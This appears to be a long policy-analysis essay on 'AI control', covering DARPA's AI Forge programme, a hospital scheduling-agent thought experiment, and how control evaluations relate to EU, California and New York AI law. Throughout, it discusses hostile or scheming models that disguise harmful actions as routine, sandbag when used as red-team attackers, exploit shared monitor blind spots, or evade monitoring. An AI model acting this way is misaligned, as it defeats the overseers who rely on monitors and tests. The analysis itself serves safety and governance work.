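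The companies have a continuing role. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, shows them as a scientific advisory board in his slides for a conference talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). On the programme page, *AI Forge*, DARPA offers them the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. DARPA has a good reason to include them, since universities need access to their models and DARPA hopes they will later invest in the research. But a company may be reluctant to endorse an agenda that treats its product as a possible saboteur, which could help explain the mild wording that followed.

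The resulting report, also called DARPA's *AI Forge*, defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". This definition is very close to alignment and broader than the engineering definition in the Singapore Consensus, which applies only once a system exists.

If a laboratory keeps a hostile model under a protocol strict enough to block all its sabotage, a control researcher would call this a success, even though the model is not executing anyone's intent. A perfectly loyal model running with no checks would satisfy DARPA's definition, but a control researcher would say that nobody was controlling it. DARPA could reply that the "AI system" includes the checks, so a hostile model and its monitors might together execute human intent. DARPA's stated aim of a "holistic control architecture" supports that reading. But "AI control" would then cover almost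 anything that makes AI work as people want.

DARPA subtitles this part of the report "Ensuring Reliable Performance" and says the research should lay the groundwork for "meaningful human control" over more capable systems, the standard from the debate on autonomous weapons. The report doesn't define that phrase, and DARPA repeated it in its public announcement, *AI Forge* (DARPA, 2026). Marge's slides describe the remedy as mechanisms, embedded in AI systems, that "reliably yield control", which would be most useful in a model that is willing to yield control.

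### The five control challenges

DARPA divides the work on control into five challenges, and only the one on sandboxing clearly starts from the research meaning.

**Verifiable steerability** is alignment work. DARPA wants methods, such as new kinds of fine-tuning, that make the model itself more reliable, so that it recognises the limits of its competence and stops to ask a person when the stakes are high. DARPA traces many failures to training objectives that did not capture what people wanted, or to abilities that worked in training but failed in a new situation. It says preventing such failures requires going beyond "external wrappers and brittle system-level guardrails", a critical but recognisable description of what control researchers build.

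The projects must also produce verifiable evidence that the model adheres to its operator's intent. Nobody yet knows how to get such evidence for a model that might be pretending to adhere. A model that asks for help when unsure would be useful to any operator, but a scheming model could ask for help with everything except its sabotage.

**Provenance** is the ordinary kind of assurance that a hospital might want from any software supplier. DARPA asks for a record of a system's history, including which parts a person wrote, which parts an AI wrote, and what has changed since the last version. The methods include cryptographic signatures and comparisons of behaviour between versions. DARPA's examples of problems are flawed training data and unverified updates, not sabotage. Control researchers could still use the record to see when a change to the model or its tools has put an earlier control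 evaluation out of date.

**Secure sandboxing** fits the research meaning best. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. DARPA tells designers to assume that the agent inside "may not be inherently trustworthy". One reason it gives is that the agent's learned goals may have diverged from its operator's intent. It suggests measures that would suit a control protocol, such as approving high-stakes actions in advance, monitoring other actions afterward, and running statistical audits.

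Sorting actions by risk is meant to save time. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each approval takes two seconds, approving all of them in advance adds more than five and a half hours of waiting. Approving only the riskiest 1% adds a little over three minutes. But the sorting then has to work even when an agent tries to disguise a harmful action as routine, which is much harder than sorting honest work correctly.

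DARPA first asks for guaranteed containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", but later asks for the strongest possible evidence of security given the trade-offs in performance. The second request is more realistic. Neither request calls for a red team to play the agent, so a project could adopt the assumption behind AI control without running the field's characteristic test.

**Runtime intervention** could belong to either field, depending on the method. DARPA wants automatic mechanisms that correct an agent while it is working, and suggests overriding the agent's prompt, taking away its tools, or altering the model's internal activity. Taking away a tool works whatever the agent's goals are, but overriding the prompt works only if the agent follows the new one. Altering internal activity doesn't need the model's cooperation, but researchers have to know which activity to alter.

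This challenge is also the closest to the stop button in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but DARPA wants the intervention to be automatic because it expects some military systems to act faster than people can supervise them in the traditional way. The officer in command would then depend on another machine to stop the system.

**Predictive evaluation** is mostly assurance. DARPA wants tests that predict how an agent will perform in the field, with results that support an assurance case, which is much like a safety case. It recognises that capable agents can game a test once they learn they are being tested, and it asks for red-teaming that looks for deception and drifting goals. This is close to a control evaluation, but the red team is trying to find out whether the model is misaligned, whereas a control evaluation assumes that it is. The result of a control evaluation therefore depends less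 on whether the model's intentions show during a test.

DARPA does ask for tests against an intelligent opponent in another part of the report, on adversarial robustness. It wants researchers to evaluate defences against AI attackers that adapt, and to develop common measures of performance under attack. But these attackers come from outside, and the defences protect the model from them. DARPA pays much less attention to a model that turns hostile without an outside attacker. In the sandboxing challenge it assumes that such a model is possible, and in the evaluation challenge it looks for signs of one, but it never plainly asks anyone to test a complete set of safeguards against one.

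### Is the broad definition a help?

DARPA's definition has the advantage of letting the programme fund several lines of defence at once, which Google DeepMind's safety plan would also have developers build. A programme that funded only containment would leave the military with well-guarded models that performed their tasks badly. The wording may also have had to be broad for eight companies and more than fifteen agencies to agree. Some people who care about alignment were pleased with the result. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a forum post that reproduces a letter from Marge, opens with a note calling the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

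The objection to using "control" this broadly is that readers can no longer tell what research was funded. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, anticipates "several" awards a year. Spread over 15 challenges, five of them on control, these awards would leave many challenges without a project. DARPA could fund one project on steerability and another on provenance and truthfully report that it was funding AI control, although neither project had tested anything against a hostile model. A minister who had heard the term from safety researchers would wrongly conclude from that report that they had.

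Both arguments are sound, because the first is about what to fund and the second is about how to describe it. DARPA could keep its broad programme and still remove most of the ambiguity by requiring each control project to state whether it assumes a cooperative, unreliable or hostile model. Elsewhere in the report, it similarly tells researchers working on corrupted training data to be explicit about the threats they address. The same requirement for control would add a sentence to each proposal. Without it, the second argument is stronger, since the label alone is no evidence of adversarial testing.

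### What has AI Forge funded or changed?

By late August 2026, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, according to *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the contractor that runs the programme's online platform. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* notes that the first round of applications had closed by then. In late October, DARPA's programme page still listed no award winners.

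DARPA had told universities in June to expect projects worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, but the first round capped each budget at $1.5 million. Each university could submit one proposal, on one challenge, for 12 months of work. Only US universities and military academies could lead a project, so Redwood Research, which gave AI control its name, could take part only as a university's partner or consultant. DARPA expects the teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so other governments and companies should be able to use any control methods the teams develop.

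DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and a second version had appeared by late November. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance. The new area includes maintaining "mission assurance" over time, which was the purpose of the old challenge on predictive evaluation. The control area no longer has separate challenges for provenance and runtime intervention.

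Control now has three challenges: enforcing authorised bounds on agents, verifying steerability as objectives and conditions change, and controlling autonomous research and experimentation. The category is tidier with assurance moved out, but it still includes steerability, so DARPA continues to count alignment work as control. The area's guiding question is whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents", which sounds more like a commander's concern than a control researcher's.

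The challenge on autonomous research develops an example from the first version, in which DARPA wanted sandboxes to restrain an AI scientist that had gone rogue. It could bring the programme closer to the research meaning, because an agent that runs its own experiments has many chances to cause harm before anyone reviews its work. But a project that only guards against careless experiments would also fit under the heading. A proposal would test its safeguards against a hostile AI scientist if it had a red team play that role.

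## On which points do the two meanings differ?

DARPA could group steerability and sandboxing together because nobody had settled where "AI control" ends and human control in general begins. To help find that boundary, suppose a network of five hospitals gives an AI agent the job of scheduling appointments, operating theatres and staff. The agent makes about 2,000 changes a day, and the managers say they have it under control. A control researcher and a health minister would both ask what the managers mean, but would look for different answers.

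### Six points of comparison

| | AI control (research sense) | Human control (policy sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control? | The organisation that runs the model | An operator, a public authority or humanity, depending on the promise |
| What do they control? | What one model can do under one set of checks | A system, a decision, an industry or the future of society |
| What threat do they plan for? | A model that is deliberately trying to cause harm | Mostly error, misuse and unaccountable power, and sometimes a model that resists |
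| What counts as success? | Harm stays acceptably unlikely in tests against a red team, and the model still does useful work | People can direct, overrule or stop AI, and somebody answers for the result |
| How long must it last? | Until the model, its tools or the checks change | Indefinitely |
| How capable can the AI be? | Not so capable that it can defeat the checks | Usually no stated limit |

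For a control researcher, the party in control is the hospital network or its supplier. Patients appear in the analysis only as people the agent might harm. A control evaluation doesn't cover whether the network should be the one to decide who waits longest, though that may be a patient's main concern.

*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) found a similar split between two Reddit forums about AI agents. Members of one forum mainly discussed oversight in terms of permissions, resource limits and ways to contain failures. Members of the other were more concerned with legitimacy, including whom to trust and who was responsible. The paper concludes that "human control" covers a range of expectations that vary with a person's role. It warns that technical safeguards may not ease worries about trust, and that disclosure may not reduce operational hazards. Forum members aren't a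 representative sample of the public, but a hospital's IT department and its patients could easily divide the same way.

The two meanings are closer on what people control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes control in general as a property of the "wider sociotechnical arrangement". A control researcher could accept that description, and would include the agent, its monitor, the reviewers and the limits on access in the arrangement. A minister would add whatever the hospitals do when the agent is off. The paper notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If the hospital network no longer employs anyone who can schedule surgery by hand, its managers will not dare to use the stop button, even though it works.

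The two meanings differ most in the threat they assume. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful human oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. The obstacles it names include the speed and scale at which agents work, their interactions with one another, and the cost of supervising a product that companies buy because it works on its own. All of these would arise even if the agent were perfectly loyal, but control researchers also plan for a disloyal one. That assumption is spreading beyond the field. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call abilities and behaviours that undermine control a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

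Success in the research sense is a matter of probability. Song and colleagues suggest combining several control strategies and trying to estimate the probability that they succeed together. Suppose the hospitals have three checks, each missing a tenth of harmful changes. If the misses are independent, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three miss the same tenth, one in ten gets past, and an adversary that knew which changes the checks miss could succeed every time.

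Success in the policy sense is more like having a right. It depends on whether patients can get a person to reconsider a decision, even if none ever asks. If they can't, the network is breaking a promise of human control, even if it goes ten years without a harmful incident.

A control result lasts until something it depends on changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose supervision relies on a passenger who can take over, which fails once the owner uses the car to transport children. Similarly, a hospital that tested its agent on outpatient appointments would have to test again before letting it assign operating theatres. No single test can support the "always" in Wong's promise or the Chinese one, so a government that intends to keep such a promise needs an institution that continues to order new tests.

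The field also accepts that people can control AI systems only up to some level of capability. Song and colleagues reason that if people are to remain in control of general-purpose agents, some systems will be uncontrollable even in principle, because human operators have limited speed, expertise and attention. Manheim and Homewood think it far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier AI robustly. Wong's sentence and the Chinese one include no such limit. Read literally, they would commit a government to preventing companies from building any system that people cannot control, which is a much larger task than supervising the systems that exist.

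Most of these differences arise because researchers assume an adversary and governments make their promises on the public's behalf. The main questions for the hospitals are therefore whether anyone has tested the agent as an adversary and whether anyone besides the managers has a say.

### One scheduling agent, four arrangements

Suppose first that the hospital network has control in both senses. The agent can move appointments and staff but cannot edit medical records or its own logs. A weaker model scores how suspicious each change is, and two schedulers review the 40 highest-scoring changes each day, or 2% of the total. Before the launch, an outside red team played the role of the agent and tried to delay urgent referrals without alerting the reviewers. The network fixed the weaknesses this exposed and repeated the exercise until it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Staff can overrule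 or stop the agent, and each hospital practises working without it twice a year. Patients can find out why the agent moved their appointments and ask a person to reconsider. The health regulator can inspect the priority rules and order changes.

Now suppose the network keeps all the technical checks, but patients have no right to an explanation and the regulator has no right to inspect. One of the priority rules sends anyone who has missed two appointments to the back of the queue. The rule most harms people who are too ill to travel or who cannot leave a relative alone, and none of them knows it exists. The monitor doesn't flag the rule because the agent is doing what the managers told it to.

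A control researcher could truthfully call this agent controlled. The managers can also command it, so if the network had promised only a stop button, it would be keeping that promise. But the public has no power over the managers. Better monitoring would only make the agent apply the rule more exactly.

Another network might respect every one of those rights but never test whether its safeguards would hold if the agent worked against them. The agent did well in an ordinary trial, staff can stop it, and the regulator has read the rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. A stop button provides only the last of these. If the agent were quietly delaying some referrals, staff would have to notice it in schedules that the agent had drawn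 up, and only patients who suspected something would appeal. The safeguards might still hold, but the network has no evidence either way. It therefore cannot claim control in the research sense, although it has not lost control either.

This network's control in the policy sense may also weaken over time. Chin and colleagues cite research in which continuous use of AI contributed to endoscopists finding fewer adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Schedulers who stop building rotas by hand could similarly lose their skill, and the hospitals would then find it harder to manage without the agent.

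In the worst arrangement, the supplier runs the agent remotely and updates it without notice. Hospital staff receive a finished schedule each morning, and anyone who wants to change it has to write to a help desk. Nobody looks for sabotage, and patients cannot appeal. The agent may still do an excellent job and shorten waiting times. If its developers succeeded in aligning it, its goals will not harm anyone. But the hospitals are relying on that success without evidence, and they have no good way to respond if the developers failed.

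The two meanings differ in who can fix a lack of control. If patients cannot appeal, the network needs a law or a regulator, which its engineers cannot supply. If no one has run a test in which someone plays the adversary, a regulator can demand one but may not have the staff to run it.

### Manheim and Homewood's line between control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood group control and oversight together as "supervision". They sort the methods by layer and by whether they apply before, during or after operation, using a framework that other researchers developed for autonomous weapons. The layers are technical, sociotechnical (people and machines working together) and governance. Control covers the technical and sociotechnical layers before and during operation. Oversight covers the governance layer at all three times, and the other two layers after operation.

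"After" means after the action under review, so someone who examines yesterday's schedule is working after the event even though the agent is still running. This resolves most of the apparent conflict with the 2026 Singapore Consensus, in which Bengio and colleagues place control after a system's deployment. Much of what they mean by control happens while the system runs, which Manheim and Homewood would count as "during".

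Oversight is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them. It can be active, with people continuously involved, or passive. Red-teaming before release and an anomaly detector that alerts a person are both preventative, but only red-teaming is active. An appeal against an automated decision is remedial. A near-miss report may repair nothing, but it can help others avoid the same failure. Preventative oversight needs control to have any effect, because a red team that finds a weakness has not fixed it.

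The distinction between control and oversight doesn't match the one between the research and policy meanings, because each meaning includes both. AI control researchers use access limits and blocking, which are control, and red-teaming, which is oversight. Governments that promise human control rely on stop buttons, which are control, and on regulators and appeals, which are oversight. The hospitals without appeals and those without a red team both have some control, but each group lacks a different kind of oversight.

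Control and oversight also have different requirements. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time what to allow. A fuel injector works too fast for a person to supervise, but engineers can define its limits because they know its possible states. They can rarely do this for a general-purpose agent. Oversight depends above all on being able to detect failures.

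Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a simple measure of supervision. Suppose a nightly audit examines 20% of the agent's changes and recognises half of the bad ones it examines, and staff fix 90% of those in time. The audit then deals with 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9%, of all bad changes. This estimate is useful for ordinary errors but could be far too optimistic against an adversary.

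A monitor that can block actions is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose the hospital's monitor can hold any change until a scheduler approves it. It looks like control because it works while the system is running. But it also looks like oversight because it works after the agent has made its decision, like an inspector at the end of a production line.

Manheim and Homewood say the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An automated factory line with human inspectors can be treated as a machine and the people who oversee it, or as a single system with a human in the loop. Management has to choose, and the choice can affect how people run the line. Manheim and Homewood generally prefer to draw the boundary around both parts. They treat a reasoning model that filters out its own unacceptable ideas as one system with a control built in, though they admit that this classification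 is arguable. By the same reasoning, the hospital's blocking monitor would be a control within a system made up of agent, monitor and schedulers.

That answer is coherent, but it makes the distinction depend on how people choose to describe a system. If a statute attached one duty to control and another to oversight, companies would have a reason to draw the boundary so that the lighter duty applied. Timing doesn't separate the two within the paper either. Red-teaming takes place before release and counts as oversight only because it stops nothing by itself, while some active oversight takes place in real time. *Regulating AI Agents* draws the line elsewhere, using "oversight" for the power to override an agent, which is control in the typology.

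It would be more useful to ask whether somebody can intervene before the harm becomes irreversible. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks sometimes discover a fraudulent payment after it has gone through and still reverse it in time. Similarly, a scheduler who finds the next morning that the agent wrongly postponed an appointment three weeks away can prevent all the harm. But if the agent cancels an emergency operation due in ten minutes, only a real-time block can prevent the harm. A rule based on the time left before harm would treat the same monitor the same way, however the hospital described its system.

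### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity", such as a person, a company or a country, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal a "system", which may include machines, other people and the entity itself. The definition excludes any goal that is "a foregone conclusion", so nobody is in control of the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Someone who sets out to win the lottery without cheating is not in control either, even if they win, because they could not do it reliably.

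Being in control has four requirements:

- **Goal-setting.** The entity must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- **A working control loop.** The system must sense its situation, decide what to do and intervene, over and over again.
- **Enough capacity.** The system must be able to deal with whatever disturbs it. The technical term is "requisite variety", from Ashby's law.
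- **Sufficient goal alignment.** The goals of the system's parts must serve the goals of the whole, at least where they affect each other.

Suppose the network's goal is to see urgent patients within two weeks. Goal-setting fails if the managers find that the agent's priorities are wrong but that replacing it would cost too much. The control loop fails if the waiting-time figures arrive a month late. A flu epidemic may bring in more patients than the clinics can hold. Alignment fails if the agent fills as many slots as possible with quick cases while urgent patients wait, and this is the only one of the four failures that requires the agent to be pursuing the wrong goal.

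Capacity and alignment can conflict. Capacity counts only if the system will use it, so spare clinic rooms don't help if the agent isn't allowed to book them. Chin and colleagues note that the rules an organisation imposes to keep its parts aligned often reduce the range of responses those parts can make. Control researchers face much the same problem when a stricter protocol makes a model less useful.

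Control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so the same hospital can show both control and the lack of it. Where patients cannot appeal, the managers control the waiting list, but a patient who needs treatment before he loses his job does not control whether he gets it in time. A manager who has lost control of Tuesday's theatre list may still control the month's waiting times.

Chin and colleagues' framework suits the policy meaning better than the research one. It makes sufficient alignment a requirement of control, whereas control researchers want outcomes to stay acceptable even without it. This requirement seems to make AI control impossible by definition, unless alignment is read broadly. The framework calls two goals aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other, so a hostile agent that can do nothing except useful scheduling might count as sufficiently aligned. This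 reading allows for AI control, but it blurs the difference between changing a model's goals and limiting its actions, which the whole research field depends on.

Chin and colleagues say that even under this broad definition, not every disappointment is a loss of control. They express control as a function, f(g, s), of a goal g and a system s. The function gives "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of reaching it, even if the entity misses the goal. If the network plans to see 95% of urgent patients on time and does so, it has not lost control, even though it has failed the other 5%.

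Yet they write in their conclusion that losses of control happen all the time, and their examples suggest a broader definition than the one they give. The first example is "People miss trains," but by their definition a commuter who catches 19 trains out of 20 is in control of catching trains. Their idea of levels explains part of this, since the commuter has lost control of catching one particular train but takes the next one and still gets to work. Even so, one miss does not show that the chance of success was low. They also list governments that lose elections. Such a government has lost control of staying in office, but only because the voters exercised their own control over who governs.

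The framework has more trouble with goals that are too easy. Chin and colleagues leave it to context, and to whoever sets the goal, to decide what counts as plausible and reliable, and they accept that being in control doesn't depend on whether the goals are good. A hospital network that aimed to see urgent patients within a year, and did, would be in control of that goal. A government could likewise keep a promise of human control by promising very little. The framework's partial remedy is to compare the target with the higher goal it is supposed to serve, which for a hospital is to treat people before they get worse.

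Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can recover control than about whether it ever fails. They compare this with stability in mathematics, where a disturbance either dies away or grows. If the hospitals lose their agent for a day, the failure dies away if they go back to paper and catch up by the weekend, but it grows if missed appointments create a backlog and the rush to clear it causes more errors. Official definitions of loss of control differ on how much recovery matters. A control evaluation usually leaves it out, because the red team's score measures how often a harmful act gets through, not how well the hospitals would cope the next day.

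## Can a control evaluation show that a developer has met its legal duties?

Suppose a red team plays the part of a hostile model, and the safeguards stop 98% of its attempts to cause harm. The developer can show a regulator that figure as good evidence that it has met part of what European and Californian law requires, but not as proof that it has fully complied. Somebody must also judge how much risk is acceptable, and the law in both places largely leaves that to the developer.

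### Duties under the EU Code

A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice must always assess the risk of loss of control, even if it thinks the risk is remote. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the steps. The developer first writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model. It then analyses the risk, using outside research and tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

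Next, the developer compares the result with risk tiers it has already defined. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's capabilities. The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If the risk is acceptable by these criteria, the developer may proceed. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

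The developer makes this judgement itself. It must justify the judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report first.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the order of these steps a safeguard, because a company that has to set its criteria first cannot loosen them to suit a release it already wants to make. The safeguard is only partial, because a company may revise its criteria between releases. If it does, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

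The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CSET, regulators will presume that companies that follow the Code comply with the Act.

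The Commission needs skilled staff to check whether that presumption is correct. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter recommended 100 people for the Commission's AI safety unit, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text. They had assumed that these rules would apply to only 5 to 15 developers.

### Duties in California and New York

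California's SB 53 is more direct about models that developers use themselves. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight mechanisms. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. The EU Code relies on lighter checks during development and does not require a full assessment until a model is about to go on the market. After release, the developer must repeat the full assessment if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

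In a control evaluation, the red team tries to circumvent oversight, so the test closely fits the subject of the Californian duty. But the duty is mostly one of disclosure. SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish, including any control evaluations it promises, but doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. A developer that promised only an internal review could therefore comply without running any control evaluations.

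Control evaluations may matter more under another part of SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company that says its safeguards work needs some basis for that claim. The prohibition does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly relied on a sound test would probably not have violated it, even if the safeguards later failed. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

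New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds little to this. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it would require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Its staff could scrutinize control evidence, but the Act does not set a standard for them to apply.

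### Why control evaluations suit these duties

Under the EU Code, control depends on whether people can "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model. A control evaluation can turn "reliably" into a claim that others can check, for example, that the safeguards stopped 98 of 100 attempts by a red team that knew how they worked.

Developers can do the same for shutdown. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each research project having its own off switch. An auditor could give the command at random times and measure the delay. The 35 seconds exclude the time it takes someone to notice that a model needs stopping.

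With a control evaluation, the regulator also doesn't have to decide whether a model is aligned, because the company can point out that its safeguards held against a team trying to defeat them.

Some of the Code's wording already treats the model as a possible adversary. Its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by "AI models" as well as by disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Developers must protect against models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. They must also test their safety measures "under adversarial pressure", and the more they rely on those measures, the more thorough the tests must be.

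That last condition means that the amount of testing required depends on the developer's argument. If a developer argues that its model is too weak to escape human control, it can test its monitors lightly. If it argues that the model might try to escape but the monitors would catch it, the developer must test the monitors thoroughly, which probably requires something like a control evaluation.

The Code's examples of adversarial pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, in which the adversary is usually a person. A developer could therefore argue that the term means pressure from people. That reading is reasonable for misuse risks but much less convincing for loss of control, where the model itself is the threat.

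The timing of control evaluations also fits the Code's reporting rules, because the changes that mean a control result is no longer valid, such as new tools, are grounds for updating the report to the AI Office.

### What a 98% success rate leaves open

Suppose the developer runs its model in 50 deployments, and the model makes one harmful attempt in each. If the safeguards stop each attempt with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

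1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, one attempt would succeed. To bring the 64% down to 5%, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

The 98% is also uncertain. If the red team made 100 attempts and two succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the safeguards' true failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts could then be anywhere from about 11% to 97%. A developer could use the Code's safety margin to account for this by basing its decision on the upper end of the interval. But to show with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail on fewer than one attempt in 1,000, the red team would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

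Independence is also a questionable assumption, because the same kind of monitor would be watching the same model in all 50 deployments. In the extreme case, the monitor would miss either every attempt or none, so there would be a 2% chance of 50 successes and a 98% chance of none. The average is still one success, but a regulator worried about catastrophes should probably prefer independent failures, since most organisations can recover more easily from one failure than from 50 at once.

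The calculation also assumes that the model will try. A control evaluation gives only the probability that an attempt succeeds, whereas the Code calls for an estimate of the probability of harm. If there is only a 1% chance that the model is the kind that would make these attempts, the 64% becomes about 0.6%. But the developer would need evidence about the model's goals to defend the 1%, and control evaluations are attractive because they do not require such evidence. A cautious developer can assume that the model will always try, but must then justify a risk of 64% or reduce it.

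The harm a successful attempt would do is a separate matter. Many companies would accept the 64% if a success meant a software fault that cost €20,000 to repair, but nobody should accept it if a success could kill dozens of people. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. This may not change the 98%, but it limits what the system could reach if an attempt succeeded.

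The figure also depends on the ability of the red team. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that the basic limitations of red-teaming can undermine a safety assessment's validity, or how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test against mediocre attackers may accurately measure how well the safeguards stop those attackers without showing how well they stop skilled ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with the EU Code and SB 53, treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may bring out more. By the same reasoning, 98% is closer to the developer's best case than to the result it should expect.

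One solution is to let the strongest available models play the attacker. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI tests the closed environments where it trains models by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or cross other security boundaries. The attackers should then be about as capable as the models that the environments have to contain.

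But a misaligned model could hold back when asked to attack, making the safeguards look better than they are. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of this kind of deception in their tests. The result of a test that uses the model as the attacker may depend on the model's intentions, even though good safeguards would work regardless of them.

Finally, the 98% figure doesn't show what level of risk the public accepts. OpenAI has used two very different thresholds for severe harm. Its legal framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as SB 53 does. Its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy from April 2025, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (OpenAI has been rewriting that policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier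 RL Training*, published in August 2026.) Both thresholds define how large a harm must be to count, but not how probable it may be before the company must stop. Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives a figure for that probability.

Some people would reject the idea of an acceptable probability altogether. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Sean Heelan, who says the public expects AI companies not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure at all. Heelan thinks a company that cannot guarantee this while training its models must solve that problem itself. But thezvi would tolerate some expected damage if the company could easily pay for it and did pay, though not if the damage could be unlimited. A control evaluation could help show that a company meets thezvi's standard, provided there was separate evidence of a limit on the damage, but it could never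 provide the guarantee that Heelan wants.

### How a safety case would connect the test to the law

A developer could combine these pieces of evidence in a safety case, arguing that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes this to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. The EU Code requires a similar conclusion, so a developer could use the Code's wording as its main claim. For the 50 deployments, the argument might have five steps.

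| Step in the argument | Evidence for it | Does a control evaluation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards stop at least 98% of harmful attempts | The red team's results | Yes, for the arrangement tested |
| The red team was at least as able as the model | Comparison of their abilities, and checks that the attackers did not hold back | In part |
| The model will make no more than 50 serious attempts | Monitoring records and alignment tests | No |
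| A successful attempt would do limited damage | Access limits and recovery drills | No |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A stated limit on risk, with reasons | No |

The last row gives the legal conclusion. A developer could be right about every row above it and still have a weak case if it chose its risk limit arbitrarily. Kasirzadeh found in 2024 that companies' safety frameworks did not rigorously justify their quantitative thresholds.

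On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" for training its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

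Several of the guidelines would supply evidence for the table. OpenAI recommends attacking its closed training environments with versions of the models taken from training runs, which would provide evidence for the first two rows. It also recommends keeping unalterable records of agents' activity. An investigator could use these records to count how often a model had tried something harmful, which would provide evidence for the third row.

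thezvi lists other parts of the guidelines, including audits, approval by senior leaders and a process for recording dissent. He considers them a good list of aspirations, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also treat an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is a useful suggestion, because a developer that investigates only successful attempts will have a poor idea of how often its model tries.

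The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safety case that followed them would not by itself show that OpenAI had managed the risks of internal use, as SB 53 requires. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had thus gone from an aspiration to a working process in seven weeks. Outsiders would have to read one of the safety cases to know whether OpenAI had worked impressively fast or the standard was not yet very demanding.

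### Who accepts or requires this evidence?

None of the three laws requires a control evaluation by name. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires a developer that relies on its safeguards to test them under pressure. Companies' own frameworks also allow such evidence but don't quite require it.

OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to assessing how effective its safeguards are. It sets three tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A Tier 3 model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control.

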